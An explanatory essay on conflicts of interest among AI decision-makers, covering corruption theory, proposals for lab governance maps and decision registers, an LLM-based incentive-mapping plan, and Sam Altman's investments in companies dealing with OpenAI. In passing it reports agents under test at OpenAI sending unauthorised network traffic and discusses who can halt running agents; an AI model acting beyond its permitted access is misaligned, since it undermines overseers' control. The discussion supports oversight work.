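# Tracking the Financial and Political Incentives of People Who Make Decisions About AI

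## What counts as corruption and conflict of interest in AI development

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A fairly small group decides how those models are released and used: the labs' executives and directors, the staff who test models for danger, the outside evaluators who check that work, and the officials who regulate or buy AI. Many of them own shares in AI companies, work for organisations that AI companies fund, or hold posts that depend on political goodwill. Tracking their incentives means recording who they are and what they stand to gain or lose, comparing that with the decisions they make, and intervening where a private interest could bias a decision.

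The proposal has no single founding text. Its definitions come mostly from medical ethics, where scholars have studied for decades how doctors and researchers take money from drug companies. Political theorists added the idea that lawful influence can also corrupt an institution, and in the 2020s a number of papers have applied parts of this work to AI.

### The terms, and an invented case

An incentive is anything a person stands to gain or lose from a decision, whether money, office, career, status or political favour. *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs*, a 2023 project plan led by Bruno Marnette and Philipp Zahn, defines incentives similarly broadly, as "factors that may encourage an entity to take a particular action", and includes ideological and psychological factors. Everybody has incentives, so saying that someone has one is not an accusation.

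A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could sway a judgment owed to someone else. The standard definition comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a version of it in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The definition has three parts. The primary interest is what the person's role obliges them to protect, such as patients' welfare or sound research. The secondary interest is something else they want, usually legitimately. The conflict is the set of circumstances that creates a risk of the secondary interest unduly influencing their judgment, and it exists even if their judgment is never affected.

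Corruption, by contrast, is an act, commonly defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*). This definition can cover company officers as well as ministers. In a working paper for the campaign group Transparency International, Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) argue that power now lies with whoever has the code and the algorithms, mostly large technology companies and governments.

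Suppose Dana tests whether a lab's new model can break into computer networks. The lab will go public in three months, and her shares will be worth about $4 million if the model ships on time. She has a conflict of interest from the day she takes the assignment, even if she later fails the model. If she reads an ambiguous result as a pass in good faith, but would have asked for a rerun had she owned no shares, she is unintentionally biased. Deleting failing runs to protect the share price would be corruption.

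Institutional corruption can occur even when every evaluator is honest and no one breaks the law. For example, an AI lab might hire outside firms to repeat its tests, then renew the contracts of the firms whose reports cause the least delay. Over a few years, the tests would get milder until they no longer served their purpose.

Because bias can be unintended, there is reason to watch people's circumstances as well as their misconduct. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, cite medical studies in which physicians reported that financial incentives did not bias them, but measurement showed that they did. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* page describes such bias as potentially a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the biased person is unaware of any change.

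People with a conflict of interest often say that they would never let money influence them, or that critics should judge the decision rather than their finances. The National Academies chapter replies to the first defense that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. It replies to the second that judging the decision takes expertise most of the people affected don't have, and that experts may not be able to judge it until after the damage is done.

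The same reasoning limits what a critic can prove by pointing to an interest. In late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to consider mandatory audits and a government power to block model releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). If Sacks is right about who would benefit, Anthropic has a conflict of interest in proposing the rules, but that doesn't settle whether the rules are good.

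### When nobody has done anything wrong

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gives the fullest definition of institutional corruption in *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013). He defines it as a systemic and strategic influence that is legal, or even ethical by current standards, but undermines an institution's effectiveness. "Systemic" means the influence is regular and predictable, and "strategic" means others use it to divert the institution. The influence can undermine effectiveness by diverting the institution from its purpose or by weakening its ability to achieve that purpose, which can include a loss of public trust. Lessig compares this to holding a magnet close to a compass, so that the needle still turns freely but no longer points north. He does not take the label to mean that an influence is bad overall, since its benefits may outweigh its costs.

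*Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) distinguishes institutional corruption from ordinary corruption in three ways. A bribed official gains something personal, gives a specific favour in return, and acts from a corrupt motive. In institutional corruption, the official gains something the job itself requires, such as campaign money or research funding, and more often gives access than action in return. The link between the gain and the return tends to subvert proper procedure, whatever anyone's motive. Real cases mix the two kinds.

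The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose view Thompson reviews, uses the word "corruption" only when the people involved intended or foresaw the harm, or could have avoided contributing to it. Otherwise he would call it corrosion. An investigator who follows Miller looks for responsible individuals, while one who follows Thompson and Lessig first examines the rules and the funding, because replacing the people would leave the pressure where it was.

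These ideas are harder to apply to a company than to a hospital, whose purpose is usually clearer. In Lessig's account an institution without a purpose cannot be corrupt, so someone has to say what a frontier lab is for. If its purpose were profit alone, a chief executive whose shares rise when a model ships would have no conflict with that purpose, because the shares would align him with the other shareholders. But some labs claim a further purpose. Anthropic has a stated commitment to developing powerful AI responsibly, and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes its governance as an attempt to balance that commitment against commercial pressure. An executive's shares can conflict with a commitment like this. Such missions may be vague and contested. Thompson responds to that kind of objection by concentrating on procedure, which in a lab would mean asking whether the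 people who assess a risk can report it without someone with a stake rewriting their findings.

### Who decides, and what they decide

Four kinds of decision matter most: releasing a model, choosing a supplier, reporting a risk, and writing a rule.

Chief executives have the largest say over releases. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first public call for a slower pace, in September 2026, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement, so companies still set their own pace. Anthropic had voluntarily pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. Executives also choose suppliers of chips and computing power.

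Directors appoint and remove executives and may have to approve large deals, but a list of decision-makers copied from the organisation chart can miss people with the power to reverse a board's decision. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that he was back four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out.

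Safety staff and outside evaluators report risks, and their choices come early and attract little attention. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. It adds that in most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

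Officials write rules, award contracts, and sometimes decide who may use a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, within days of their release to a small group of vetted organisations, and restored it about three weeks later. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) describes this as more an agency's judgment call than the application of a written statute. An official weighing national security against the needs of companies defending their networks has two conflicting public duties, which the medical literature calls a conflict of obligation. It becomes a conflict of interest if the official also owns shares in a rival lab.

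### The forms a conflict can take

Outside holdings are stakes in other businesses whose value the holder's decisions could affect. An executive might choose a supplier he has invested in (Altman's personal investments in companies that deal with OpenAI raise this question), or an official might own shares in a company she regulates.

Dana's problem, holding equity in one's own company, is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, which makes it harder to find an auditor with no stake. The nearest medical parallel is a researcher with shares in a small biotechnology firm, where a single clinical trial can multiply the shares' value or wipe it out.

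Dependence on a funder affects evaluators, academics and charities. Lessig calls the general pattern "dependence corruption", in which an institution comes to rely on someone other than those it is meant to rely on. Machine learning researchers commonly have ties to companies but almost never declare conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding searched the text of 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the purely academic papers mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, while only three papers in the whole set contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. A keyword search is imprecise, and an acknowledgement need not mean a conflict, but these limitations cannot account for such a wide gap.

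Career interests are harder to see than financial ones. An evaluator may hope for a job at the lab she is judging, and a junior researcher may not want to be the person who held up a launch. *Conflict of Interest* (MacKenzie and Cronstein, 2006) lists recognition, promotion and competition for funding among the potent influences on physicians. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* adds that researchers can let such interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". Most policies still concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more.

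Officials can use political favour to reward or threaten AI companies. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk, which blocks it from Pentagon contracts. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued, with mixed results in the courts by mid-April. Executives setting policy on military use now know that a refusal can bring this kind of penalty. Informal power also gives officials opportunities for corruption. When the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, the blogger thezvi warned in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that such ad hoc control "enables massive corruption". This was a prediction about incentives, with no evidence that anyone had taken anything.

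### The proposal in five steps

Put together from these sources, the proposal runs as follows.

1. Identify who decides. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an identifiable person with defined authority behind each consequential decision, early ones included, because a committee is hard to question afterwards.
2. Find what that person stands to gain or lose, in each of the five forms above.
3. Match interests to decisions. Shares in a chip maker matter when their owner is choosing a chip supplier, and hardly at all when she is choosing a law firm.
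4. Apply a remedy in proportion to the risk.
5. Check the result. Someone has to find out whether the remedy changed any decisions, for instance by counting how many risk reports met a challenge and how many changed because of it.

The matching takes judgment because conflicts come in degrees. The National Academies chapter offers six questions to guide it. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The other three concern the harm that influence could do: how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to others.

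A release decision at a frontier lab looks bad on nearly all six counts. The equity can be worth a fortune, the relationship lasts for years, and the consequences may reach far outside the company. Accountability is weak, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined AI companies' published safety policies and found that most document no structural separation between the people who assess risks and those who decide. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board risk committee responsible for AI safety; both scored 90 per cent.

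### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

The order is rough, because a ban on small gifts costs people less than the forced sale of a large shareholding.

Disclosure means that Dana reports her shares to the board, a regulator or the public. It takes little effort, and most of the other remedies depend on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on openness, includes a statement of its own team's ties, using a deliberately broad definition of a conflict. But disclosure doesn't remove the interest, and some experiments suggest that it can even make biased advice worse. Köbis and colleagues stress that published data does little until a prosecutor, journalist or civil society group acts on it.

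When a decision-maker who owns shares in the company recuses themselves, a colleague without shares decides instead. This works when the decision can be separated from the person's other work and such a colleague exists. A lab that pays everyone partly in equity may have no such colleague, and a chief executive can hardly withdraw from every decision that affects the company's value.

Dana can still use her expertise to run the tests if someone with no stake in the result approves it. Boards can handle related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and one of its insiders or an insider's business, in the same way. Hospitals may make a comparable exception, under safeguards, by letting a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design its first trial because nobody else understands it well enough. The reviewers must have no conflicts of their own, or this remedy can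 fail without anyone noticing.

Changing how Dana is paid weakens the link between her decision and her reward. The lab could pay her in cash, drop any bonus tied to the launch date, or bar her from selling shares for several years. A long lock-up makes next quarter's share price matter less to her, though she still gains if the company does well. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and ask for a challenger whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through. Promotion is harder to protect than pay, because a manager may hold a delay against the challenger whatever the contract says.

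Divestment means that Dana sells the shares. Once she has sold them all, she no longer has a financial stake, but she still hopes for a career at the lab.

Prohibition bars people with certain interests from certain roles. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while others on the audit need only disclose theirs. This is a compromise, because so many experts in the field own shares. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and labs. Thompson compares such rules to abstinence, because officials avoid the circumstances that have led to corruption before instead of taking precautions within them.

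However, a ban does not replace the lost money. Drug research still needs funding after a university stops taking money directly from drug companies, and AI evaluators who turn down the labs' fees will need another funder.

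## Proposals to map who decides and what they stand to gain

Applying any of these remedies requires knowing who makes a decision and what that person has at stake. Two proposals each cover about half of this. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues asked frontier labs to publish who has the power to stop a project. *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs*, posted on 8 December 2023, is a plan to use language models to infer from public documents what the people and organisations in them want.

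### Asking labs who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, and want the answers in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a training run, a release or an AI agent that is already running, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
- Which outsiders check that decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
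- What happens once AI systems help to build new ones faster than anyone can check the results?

The proposals set a standard that a press office would find hard to meet. Each answer must include a named person, a date, a number that an outsider could measure, and a power to stop work that someone has either used or tested in front of independent observers. The right to recommend a delay does not count as such a power. A lab that has never stopped anything can still pass by admitting it.

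In the governance map, a lab names who can stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents that operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). For each of these powers, it also names who can override that person and which body must be told about an override. Suppose a lab reports that its head of safety can halt a release, the chief executive can overrule her, and the board must be told of an override within a week. Readers would notice that her own boss can overrule her, and that the board may find out after the model is public. The lab would probably leave the space for outsiders blank.

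A map like this records formal power, which can differ from actual power. An OpenAI map from early November 2023 would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it would have left out the employees and investors who helped bring him back. This is a good reason to insist on a tested stop, though no drill would reproduce a staff revolt.

The decision register covers individual decisions, including the early ones that make a release hard to avoid. Before acting, the lab records who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It adds the outcome later. The public gets a summary, and an independent supervisor reads the whole entry. The supervisor keeps the objectors' names confidential so that junior employees can object without being punished, but anyone who overrides a warning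 is named publicly. Rosenbacke and colleagues care more about how many decisions changed after a challenge than about how many projects the lab stopped, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on.

Finally, the lab publishes how long each generation of models took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to finish a review whose scope the team had set beforehand. If building took two months and checking took three, the lab could have its next model ready before anyone had finished checking the last. The lab would therefore publish a rule in advance, called "the line", on what reviewers must complete before the next major step. If the lab then went ahead early, everyone could see that it had broken its own rule.

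The numbers show a kind of delay that can matter a great deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's engineers, who saw unauthorised traffic from agents under test in May 2026 but only understood its wider significance after an audit in July. The numbers don't measure safety, because a slow review can still be a bad one. A lab can also manipulate them, for instance by starting the building clock late, so Rosenbacke and colleagues eventually want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks.

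For now they ask labs only to publish, because a lab can do that alone, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. A contract giving an outsider the power to call a halt would come later, followed by a law. They expect every lab to express support and most to publish something well written that nobody can check. They also warn that a governance map shows outsiders where to apply pressure, and that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

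For tracking incentives, the map's main gap is that it lists people's powers but not their financial holdings. A lab could fill in every line without revealing that the person who approves releases owns $50 million of its shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to asking for this disclosure. They want supervisors to declare their interests, and in an appendix they cite the British register of MPs' financial interests and comment that people who ask or answer the three questions should say what they stand to gain. Adding one column to the map would apply this to the people it names.

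### Having language models read the documents

*Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* proposes using language models to work out what decision-makers stand to gain. Two non-profits, the AI Objectives Institute and MetaGov, were to run the project. They argued that journalists, historians and economists already model incentives by hand, but that a small team can read only a limited amount. A language model can read far more, and the team can change its approach by rewriting the prompts.

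An invented case shows how the pipeline would work. Ingrid sits on the board of a lab that is about to choose a chip supplier. She has money in Atlas, an investment fund that owns part of one of the bidders.

A model first lists the people and organisations in each document. The pipeline then looks up each name on Wikipedia to find a unique identifier. A name like "Atlas" could refer to a fund, a missile or a mountain range, so if several pages fit, a model picks one from their descriptions. The team had already built this part and reported that it worked well in many cases. But an incentive tracker also needs to identify private funds and mid-level safety evaluators, which rarely have Wikipedia pages. Company registers would help identify the funds.

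Next, a model answers a long series of questions about each entity, including what its stated goals are, what it seems to be optimising for, which outcomes it would welcome or fear, what actions it could take, and what resources it has. Asking about stated and apparent goals separately is sensible because a company's press releases and its behaviour may suggest different goals.

Clustering software then merges similar answers, so that "win the chip contract" and "become the lab's supplier" count as one goal. The team would concentrate on the questions that produced consistent answers and use them to draw up a fixed list of goals. They would then run the documents through the model again with that list, because in their experiments models did much better with a clear target. The list may omit an interest that only one document mentions, which is a drawback for anyone looking for conflicts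 of interest.

The result is a matrix with a row for each entity and a column for each goal. Each cell collects the passages that link the two. For Ingrid's lab, part of it might look like this:

| | Lab buys from the supplier | Lab delays its next model |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | In favour: a magazine profile mentions her stake in Atlas | No evidence |
| Atlas | In favour: its annual letter lists the supplier as a holding | Against: the letter expects chip orders this year |
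| Head of safety | No evidence | In favour: she asked for longer tests in a talk |

Readers can check the cells because they contain quotations. The plan is not quite consistent about whether the cells will also contain scores. It says this first phase will attach only text to them, since a number may force a choice between contradictory sources, but it also mentions "aggregated scores for each cell", which would bring back that problem.

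### Adding up an indirect stake

*Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* describes another matrix that records which entities influence each other, such as a major shareholder influencing a company. Where the matrix records ownership percentages, it also shows how much a person would gain from a decision.

Suppose Ingrid owns 20 per cent of Atlas, and Atlas owns 10 per cent of the supplier. Her indirect share of the supplier is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. If the lab's contract would raise the supplier's value by $500 million, Atlas gains $50 million and Ingrid gains $10 million, before fees and tax. If she also owns 1 per cent of the supplier directly, her total share is 3 per cent, and she gains $15 million. To find a person's total share, one multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership and adds the results. Neither of Ingrid's links looks alarming by itself, and the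 supplier's list of shareholders would not show her indirect stake, so a tool that did this calculation for every director and every supplier would be useful.

The 2 per cent measures Ingrid's financial stake, not her control. The manager of Atlas may vote all of the fund's shares, which could give the manager a large say over the supplier and Ingrid none, even if the manager has hardly any money in the fund. A good map would need separate links for ownership and control. The team recognised that "influence" has many meanings and planned to try several definitions.

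### From map to prediction

The pipeline also links goals to one another. One option in *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* is to draw an arrow from event A to event B if P(B|A), the probability of B given A, is well above P(B). This test can't show which way the arrow should point. P(B|A)/P(B) always equals P(A|B)/P(A), so if B is twice as likely given A, A is also twice as likely given B. If chip contracts and rising share prices tend to go together, the contract may have raised the price, or a company that was already doing well may have been more likely to win the contract. The team would need to know the order of events, or have other evidence, to tell which.

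In the second phase, models would turn the map into numerical forecasts. They would take probabilities from the sources, or guess where the sources had none, with help from worked examples by professional forecasters. The team considered Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of different events, and game theory. In the game theory approach, a model lists each person's possible actions, estimates what the person would gain from each, and predicts which one they will choose. Ingrid would gain $10 million by voting for the supplier and nothing by voting for its rival, so the model would predict a vote for the supplier. But if the supplier also has the best chips, she would vote for it anyway, so the forecast could be right every time without showing that money had influenced her.

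Language models may also give payoffs the wrong weight. Chen and Hansen (2025) found that off-the-shelf language-model agents cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded too little to incentives. If this carries over to forecasts about people, the models would underestimate how far Ingrid's stake might sway her. It may not carry over, since playing a game is different from predicting how someone else will play it, and newer models may behave differently. Chen and Hansen address the problem by further training the agents on strategies that are optimal for a stated set of preferences. To use that method for Ingrid, the team would have to state her preferences, which the map is meant to identify.

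### What public documents leave out

The 20 per cent is the least reliable number in Ingrid's case, because private funds seldom name their investors publicly. *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* notes that information about major shareholders is often public. That is true of listed companies, but much of the AI industry's money is in private ones.

Loans can be harder to find than shares, and they can matter more. If Ingrid has borrowed $30 million against her stake in Atlas, a fall in the fund's value could lead the lender to demand repayment. Losing the contract might then ruin her, even though her share of the supplier is only 2 per cent. A map built from press coverage would also miss her husband's investments and any job the supplier had quietly offered her.

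Speeches and interviews give some evidence of whether people are motivated by ideology, status or power, but it is unreliable because people tend to describe their own motives kindly and their opponents' unkindly. The plan would therefore record who claims what about whom, without deciding who is right, and build separate models from opposing sources so that readers can compare them. This is fair, but readers would still have to judge for themselves whether a chief executive is after power. Coverage is also uneven, with thousands of articles about the chief executives of the large labs and hardly any public information about most of the staff who test models for danger.

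A map of incentives could record the size of a financial stake correctly and still be wrong about which policies its owner will favor. *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* suggests attaching an automatic note to posts by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, saying that his firm has invested billions in AI and so has an incentive to oppose AI regulation of any sort. The investments are a fact, but the incentive is inferred from them, and "any sort" overstates it, because an investor in a big lab might profit from the kind of costly rules that David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking.

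### Errors and propaganda

A mistake in one of these maps can attribute an interest to someone who doesn't have it. To calculate Ingrid's 2 per cent, the pipeline has to correctly identify her, identify Atlas, and read two percentages. If it gets each of these right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all four right about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). In a map with a thousand such chains, about 185 would contain at least one error.

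*Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* describes plans to check samples of the extracted statements, consult experts on technical subjects, pay online participants to verify the information, and use language models to flag doubtful entries. If numerical forecasts looked unreliable, the team would release only the text. They also planned to ask users whether the incentives seemed plausible. This is a much weaker test, because a false report that a venture capitalist owns AI shares would still be plausible. The paper also raises the concern that wrong conclusions might feed into later models and that some predictions might fulfil themselves. For example, if a published map marks a director as hostile to delays, her colleagues may stop raising them with her.

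The team accepted that there was no complete solution to propaganda. They planned to have a separate group write deliberately skewed snippets to test whether readers could spot them, and to avoid recent data on active conflicts. They still thought publication would do more good than harm, because a state-sponsored troll farm can already access the same sources, while its targets would learn something about its motives. This is hard to reconcile with the project's rationale that assembling such information by hand takes too much work. A free tool would help small groups that want to smear a regulator but, unlike a government, often can't pay for that work.

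The plan has no procedure for people to dispute the map's entries about them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose work includes advising on public integrity, wants public bodies that use AI against corruption to provide a way to challenge the results, keep an audit trail of how they obtained their evidence, and leave sensitive decisions to humans. The design by Rosenbacke and colleagues has a rule that would suit an incentive map well. An organisation sees a judgment about itself before publication, and its reply appears unedited alongside.

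### Whether anyone built it

The team hoped to have prototypes in early 2024 and a free open-source tool by the end of that year. No public release appears to have followed. Marnette's page on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the plan, lists no follow-up. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI • Objectives • Institute* (2023), a directory entry last updated in March 2024, lists three projects at the institute, none of them an incentive-modelling tool, though the project would barely have started by then. Money may have been a problem, since the team still needed to raise funds and the $500,000 grant described in Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) was for two other projects.

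Parts of the pipeline exist elsewhere. SourcePulse's *llmgraph* describes an open-source program that uses language models to turn Wikipedia pages into graphs of linked people, films or concepts. This resembles the pipeline's extraction and linking steps, but doesn't cover what anyone wants. The OECD says that AI could map the relationships between lobbyists, politicians and companies and reveal conflicts of interest, but lists this as a future use. People have made maps by hand, such as the OpenAI Files, which cover a single company. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that reading the documents is probably no longer the hard part, but they still can't find holdings that no document mentions.

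### Whether money is the main motive

A sceptic could object that such a map tracks the wrong thing, even if its figures are accurate. Many people work on AI because they believe it will transform the world, or because they want to be the ones who build it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. A list of the two men's shareholdings probably wouldn't have predicted which of them would leave.

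The sceptic is right that a map of holdings is a poor guide to character. *Modeling incentives at scale using LLMs* concedes that material incentives are not people's only motive, which is why the team wanted notes like the one about Andreessen to read as context rather than as warnings. But money can sway a close judgment even if conviction decides all the others. It can also make a conviction harder to give up. A founder who comes to doubt that her model is safe has to admit a mistake, and if she owns a large stake, she may also have to give up a fortune.

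People also can't divest a belief the way Ingrid can sell her stake in Atlas, and a lab that screened out strong beliefs about AI would lose many of its best people. It can instead make sure that the people who challenge a decision don't all share the same beliefs. The governance map is more useful than any guess about psychology for dealing with the wish for power, because it is a problem if one person holds most of the powers and nobody can override him, whether or not he wanted that.

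Together, the two proposals would give outsiders some evidence of how much money affects decisions at a given lab. For example, the register might show that executives with large shareholdings overrode 15 of 20 warnings that would have delayed a launch, while executives with small ones overrode 6 of 20 similar warnings. Seniority or temperament, rather than money, might explain the gap, since the people with the most shares are often the founders. If there were no gap, the sceptic would have a much better case, and making those executives sell their shares would probably change few decisions.

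## Sam Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's deals with them

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its members had no reliable list of what he owned or of how his investments related to the company's deals. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Some of them also thought he had disclosed too little about his startup investments for anyone to tell how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint republished in April 2026.

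Altman had previously run Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains young startups, and had built up stakes in hundreds of companies. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (2024) put the holdings he controlled at at least $2.8 billion early that year. Mathews found in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (2023) that Altman's firm Hydrazine Capital launched a new fund in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and took $75 million for it from the university's endowment, which had also invested in OpenAI.

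OpenAI told Mathews that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments". Altman had said that summer that his approach to conflicts was to avoid anything directly an issue for the company he ran and to "disclose everything".

### The Startup Fund and the new conflict policy

Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund is the clearest example of something the directors say they didn't know. The fund raised $175 million to buy stakes in young AI companies. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned it, although he was claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) lists this among her main allegations. According to Fortune (2024), regulatory filings listed Altman as owning more than 75 per cent of the fund, but OpenAI's spokesman said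 that he had put in none of his own money and would get no financial benefit from it. Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024.

If the spokesman was right, Altman controlled the fund without having a financial stake in it. His control would still have been worth knowing about, because whoever controls a fund like this can influence which startups get money with OpenAI's name attached, and Altman's stakes in hundreds of startups may have given him reasons to prefer some of them.

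OpenAI replied to Toner that an independent review had found the old board's decision to remove Altman was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. That finding about the directors' reasons does not settle whether Altman had told them about the fund. Former directors later testified that they removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports.

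After Altman's return, a new board said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. It also strengthened the conflict policy, but never published the details. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said in a 2024 statement quoted by Business Insider that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments". That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it because they don't know what the policies require.

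### The nine companies

In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a document listing nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's holdings in them on 31 December 2025. The table draws mainly on a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

| Company | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
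|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity, 2024 and 2026 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A deal of some kind |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A partnership |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing contract, first put at $10 billion and later at $20 billion |
| Reddit (social media) | None left; over $600 million in 2024 | $200 million data deal, 2024 |
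| Lattice (staff management software) | Value unclear | Details unclear |
| Humane (AI devices) | Value unclear | Details unclear |
| Software Applications (AI software) | Value unclear | Details unclear |
| Formation Bio (AI drug development) | Value unclear | Details unclear |

The four stakes with known values total about $2.6 billion, and Helion accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. OpenAI bought some of the companies on Molo's list outright, according to the trial report *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026).

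Altman's interests and OpenAI's business probably overlap at more than nine companies, because the list of nine left out firms that had only negotiated with OpenAI. In June 2026 the Journal examined more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio and found at least ten that had reached deals with OpenAI or were discussing them. That figure comes from a Chinese-language summary by Wallstreetcn, *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). Its headline calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, so its descriptions are less trustworthy than its figures.

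### Helion

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. It has no revenue, and it missed its own 2024 target for its test machine to produce more electricity than it consumed, though it says the machine has reached other technical milestones. Altman became chairman in 2015 and put in $375 million in 2021, his largest investment up to then. He confirmed in court that he owns about a third of the company, according to GeekWire.

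Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and vouched for it being a good deal. The two companies signed a first agreement in 2024, which gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy electricity in the future. Altman said that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. As of his testimony, OpenAI had not received any power from Helion.

Altman also sought money for Helion from OpenAI's investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI when Altman asked it to join a Helion funding round, according to the Journal's source. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. The OpenAI negotiations gave SoftBank a reason to please Altman that was unrelated to Helion's merits. Altman could not have addressed this by recusing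 himself at OpenAI, because OpenAI had no decision to make about the Helion investment.

By early 2026 Helion was running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in a planned $1 billion round that would value Helion at around $35 billion. The previous round, announced in January 2025, had valued it at $5.4 billion.

Those figures give a rough idea of what Altman stood to gain. If his $1.7 billion stake was based on the $5.4 billion valuation, he owned about 31.5 per cent of the company (1.7/5.4). At a $35 billion valuation, the same share would be worth about $11 billion (0.315 × 35), a paper gain of $9.3 billion. This assumes that his shares would fetch the same price as the new ones and that he bought no more shares.

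It also leaves out dilution, the fall in his percentage when Helion issues new shares. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would be worth $34 billion and his about $10.7 billion. Issuing shares to staff or lenders would reduce that further.

OpenAI's $500 million would have gone to Helion in exchange for shares, not to Altman. He would have gained because the round put a new price on the Helion shares he already owned, and OpenAI, which he ran, would have helped set that price. Even a paper gain could be useful to him, because he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line that he uses to invest in other companies.

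OpenAI turned down the proposal. Staff who considered it doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some were unnerved that their chief executive was asking the company to back a business he stood to profit from. A few stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

OpenAI agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. This is apparently the March 2026 agreement that Altman said in court he knew about, though not in detail. He left Helion's board that month. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* quotes him as saying that he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his financial interest, but that leaving would make things easier for both companies.

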